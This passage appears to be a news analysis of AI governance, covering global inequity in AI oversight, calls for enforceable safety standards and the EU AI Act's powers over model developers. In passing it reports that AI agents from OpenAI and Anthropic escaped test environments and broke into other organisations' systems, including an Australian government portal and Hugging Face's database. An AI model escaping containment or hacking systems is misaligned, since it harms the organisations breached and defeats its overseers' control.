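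Poorer countries have the least say in every one of the four arrangements except the UN. Algeria's foreign minister told the same meeting that Africa has 18% of the world's people and 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and that it refuses to become "a lab rat" for the technology. Kenya is the only African country on OpenAI's list of institutes. The leaders who signed the September call asked for every region to have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", but did not say who would pay.

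Rich countries have a selfish reason to pay. Australia has a safety institute, yet it learned from an email that OpenAI's agent had broken into an Australian government portal. A health ministry with two computer technicians would be even less likely to notice a break-in, and a reporting network with no members in most of the world would have nobody to call there.

Wheeler's main complaint is about enforcement. He would accept the companies' offer if civil society and governments helped write the standards and if the result were enforceable, since otherwise it is "only a suggestion, not a standard". He cites the penalties behind the money-laundering and banking rules. OpenAI could correctly reply that it asked Congress for mandatory rules in September and that voluntary specifications often become law. But its international paper includes no penalty, and the White House has said it does not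 intend to license models, so for now the specifications would have to become law somewhere else.

Wheeler also wants the standards to cover how AI companies treat competitors, for example by guaranteeing outside developers access to computing power. These are reasonable aims for competition law, but adding them to a safety agreement would give every government more reasons to refuse it.

### What enforcement looks like in Europe

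The European Union already has most of the powers that Altman's forum would lack. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. It can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model, with outside experts and access to the source code if necessary. It can then require changes, restrict sales or have the model withdrawn from the European market.

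Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, several hundred times New York's top penalty of $3 million. Companies can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The EU needed no treaty or international inspectorate for this because developers don't want to lose its market.

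According to Tanner and colleagues, European governments postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. These duties include the human oversight requirements of Article 14.

In what would be the first big test, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both how they contain and test their models. Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found that either company broke the law.

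It isn't certain that the law applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this puts the escapes beyond the Commission's reach. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent did get into Hugging Face's database. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and the escapes weren't planned. The Commission has a better argument in the Act's requirement that developers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. A company could answer that this duty begins only once it has put that particular model on the market.

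If the companies win that argument, the Commission will have strong powers over finished products but weak ones over laboratory work. This summer's incidents began in the laboratory, and OpenAI wants to measure automated research there. In that case, the Commission could take a chatbot off the market in 27 countries, but it would be unable to fine a developer under the AI Act if an unreleased agent broke into a European hospital.
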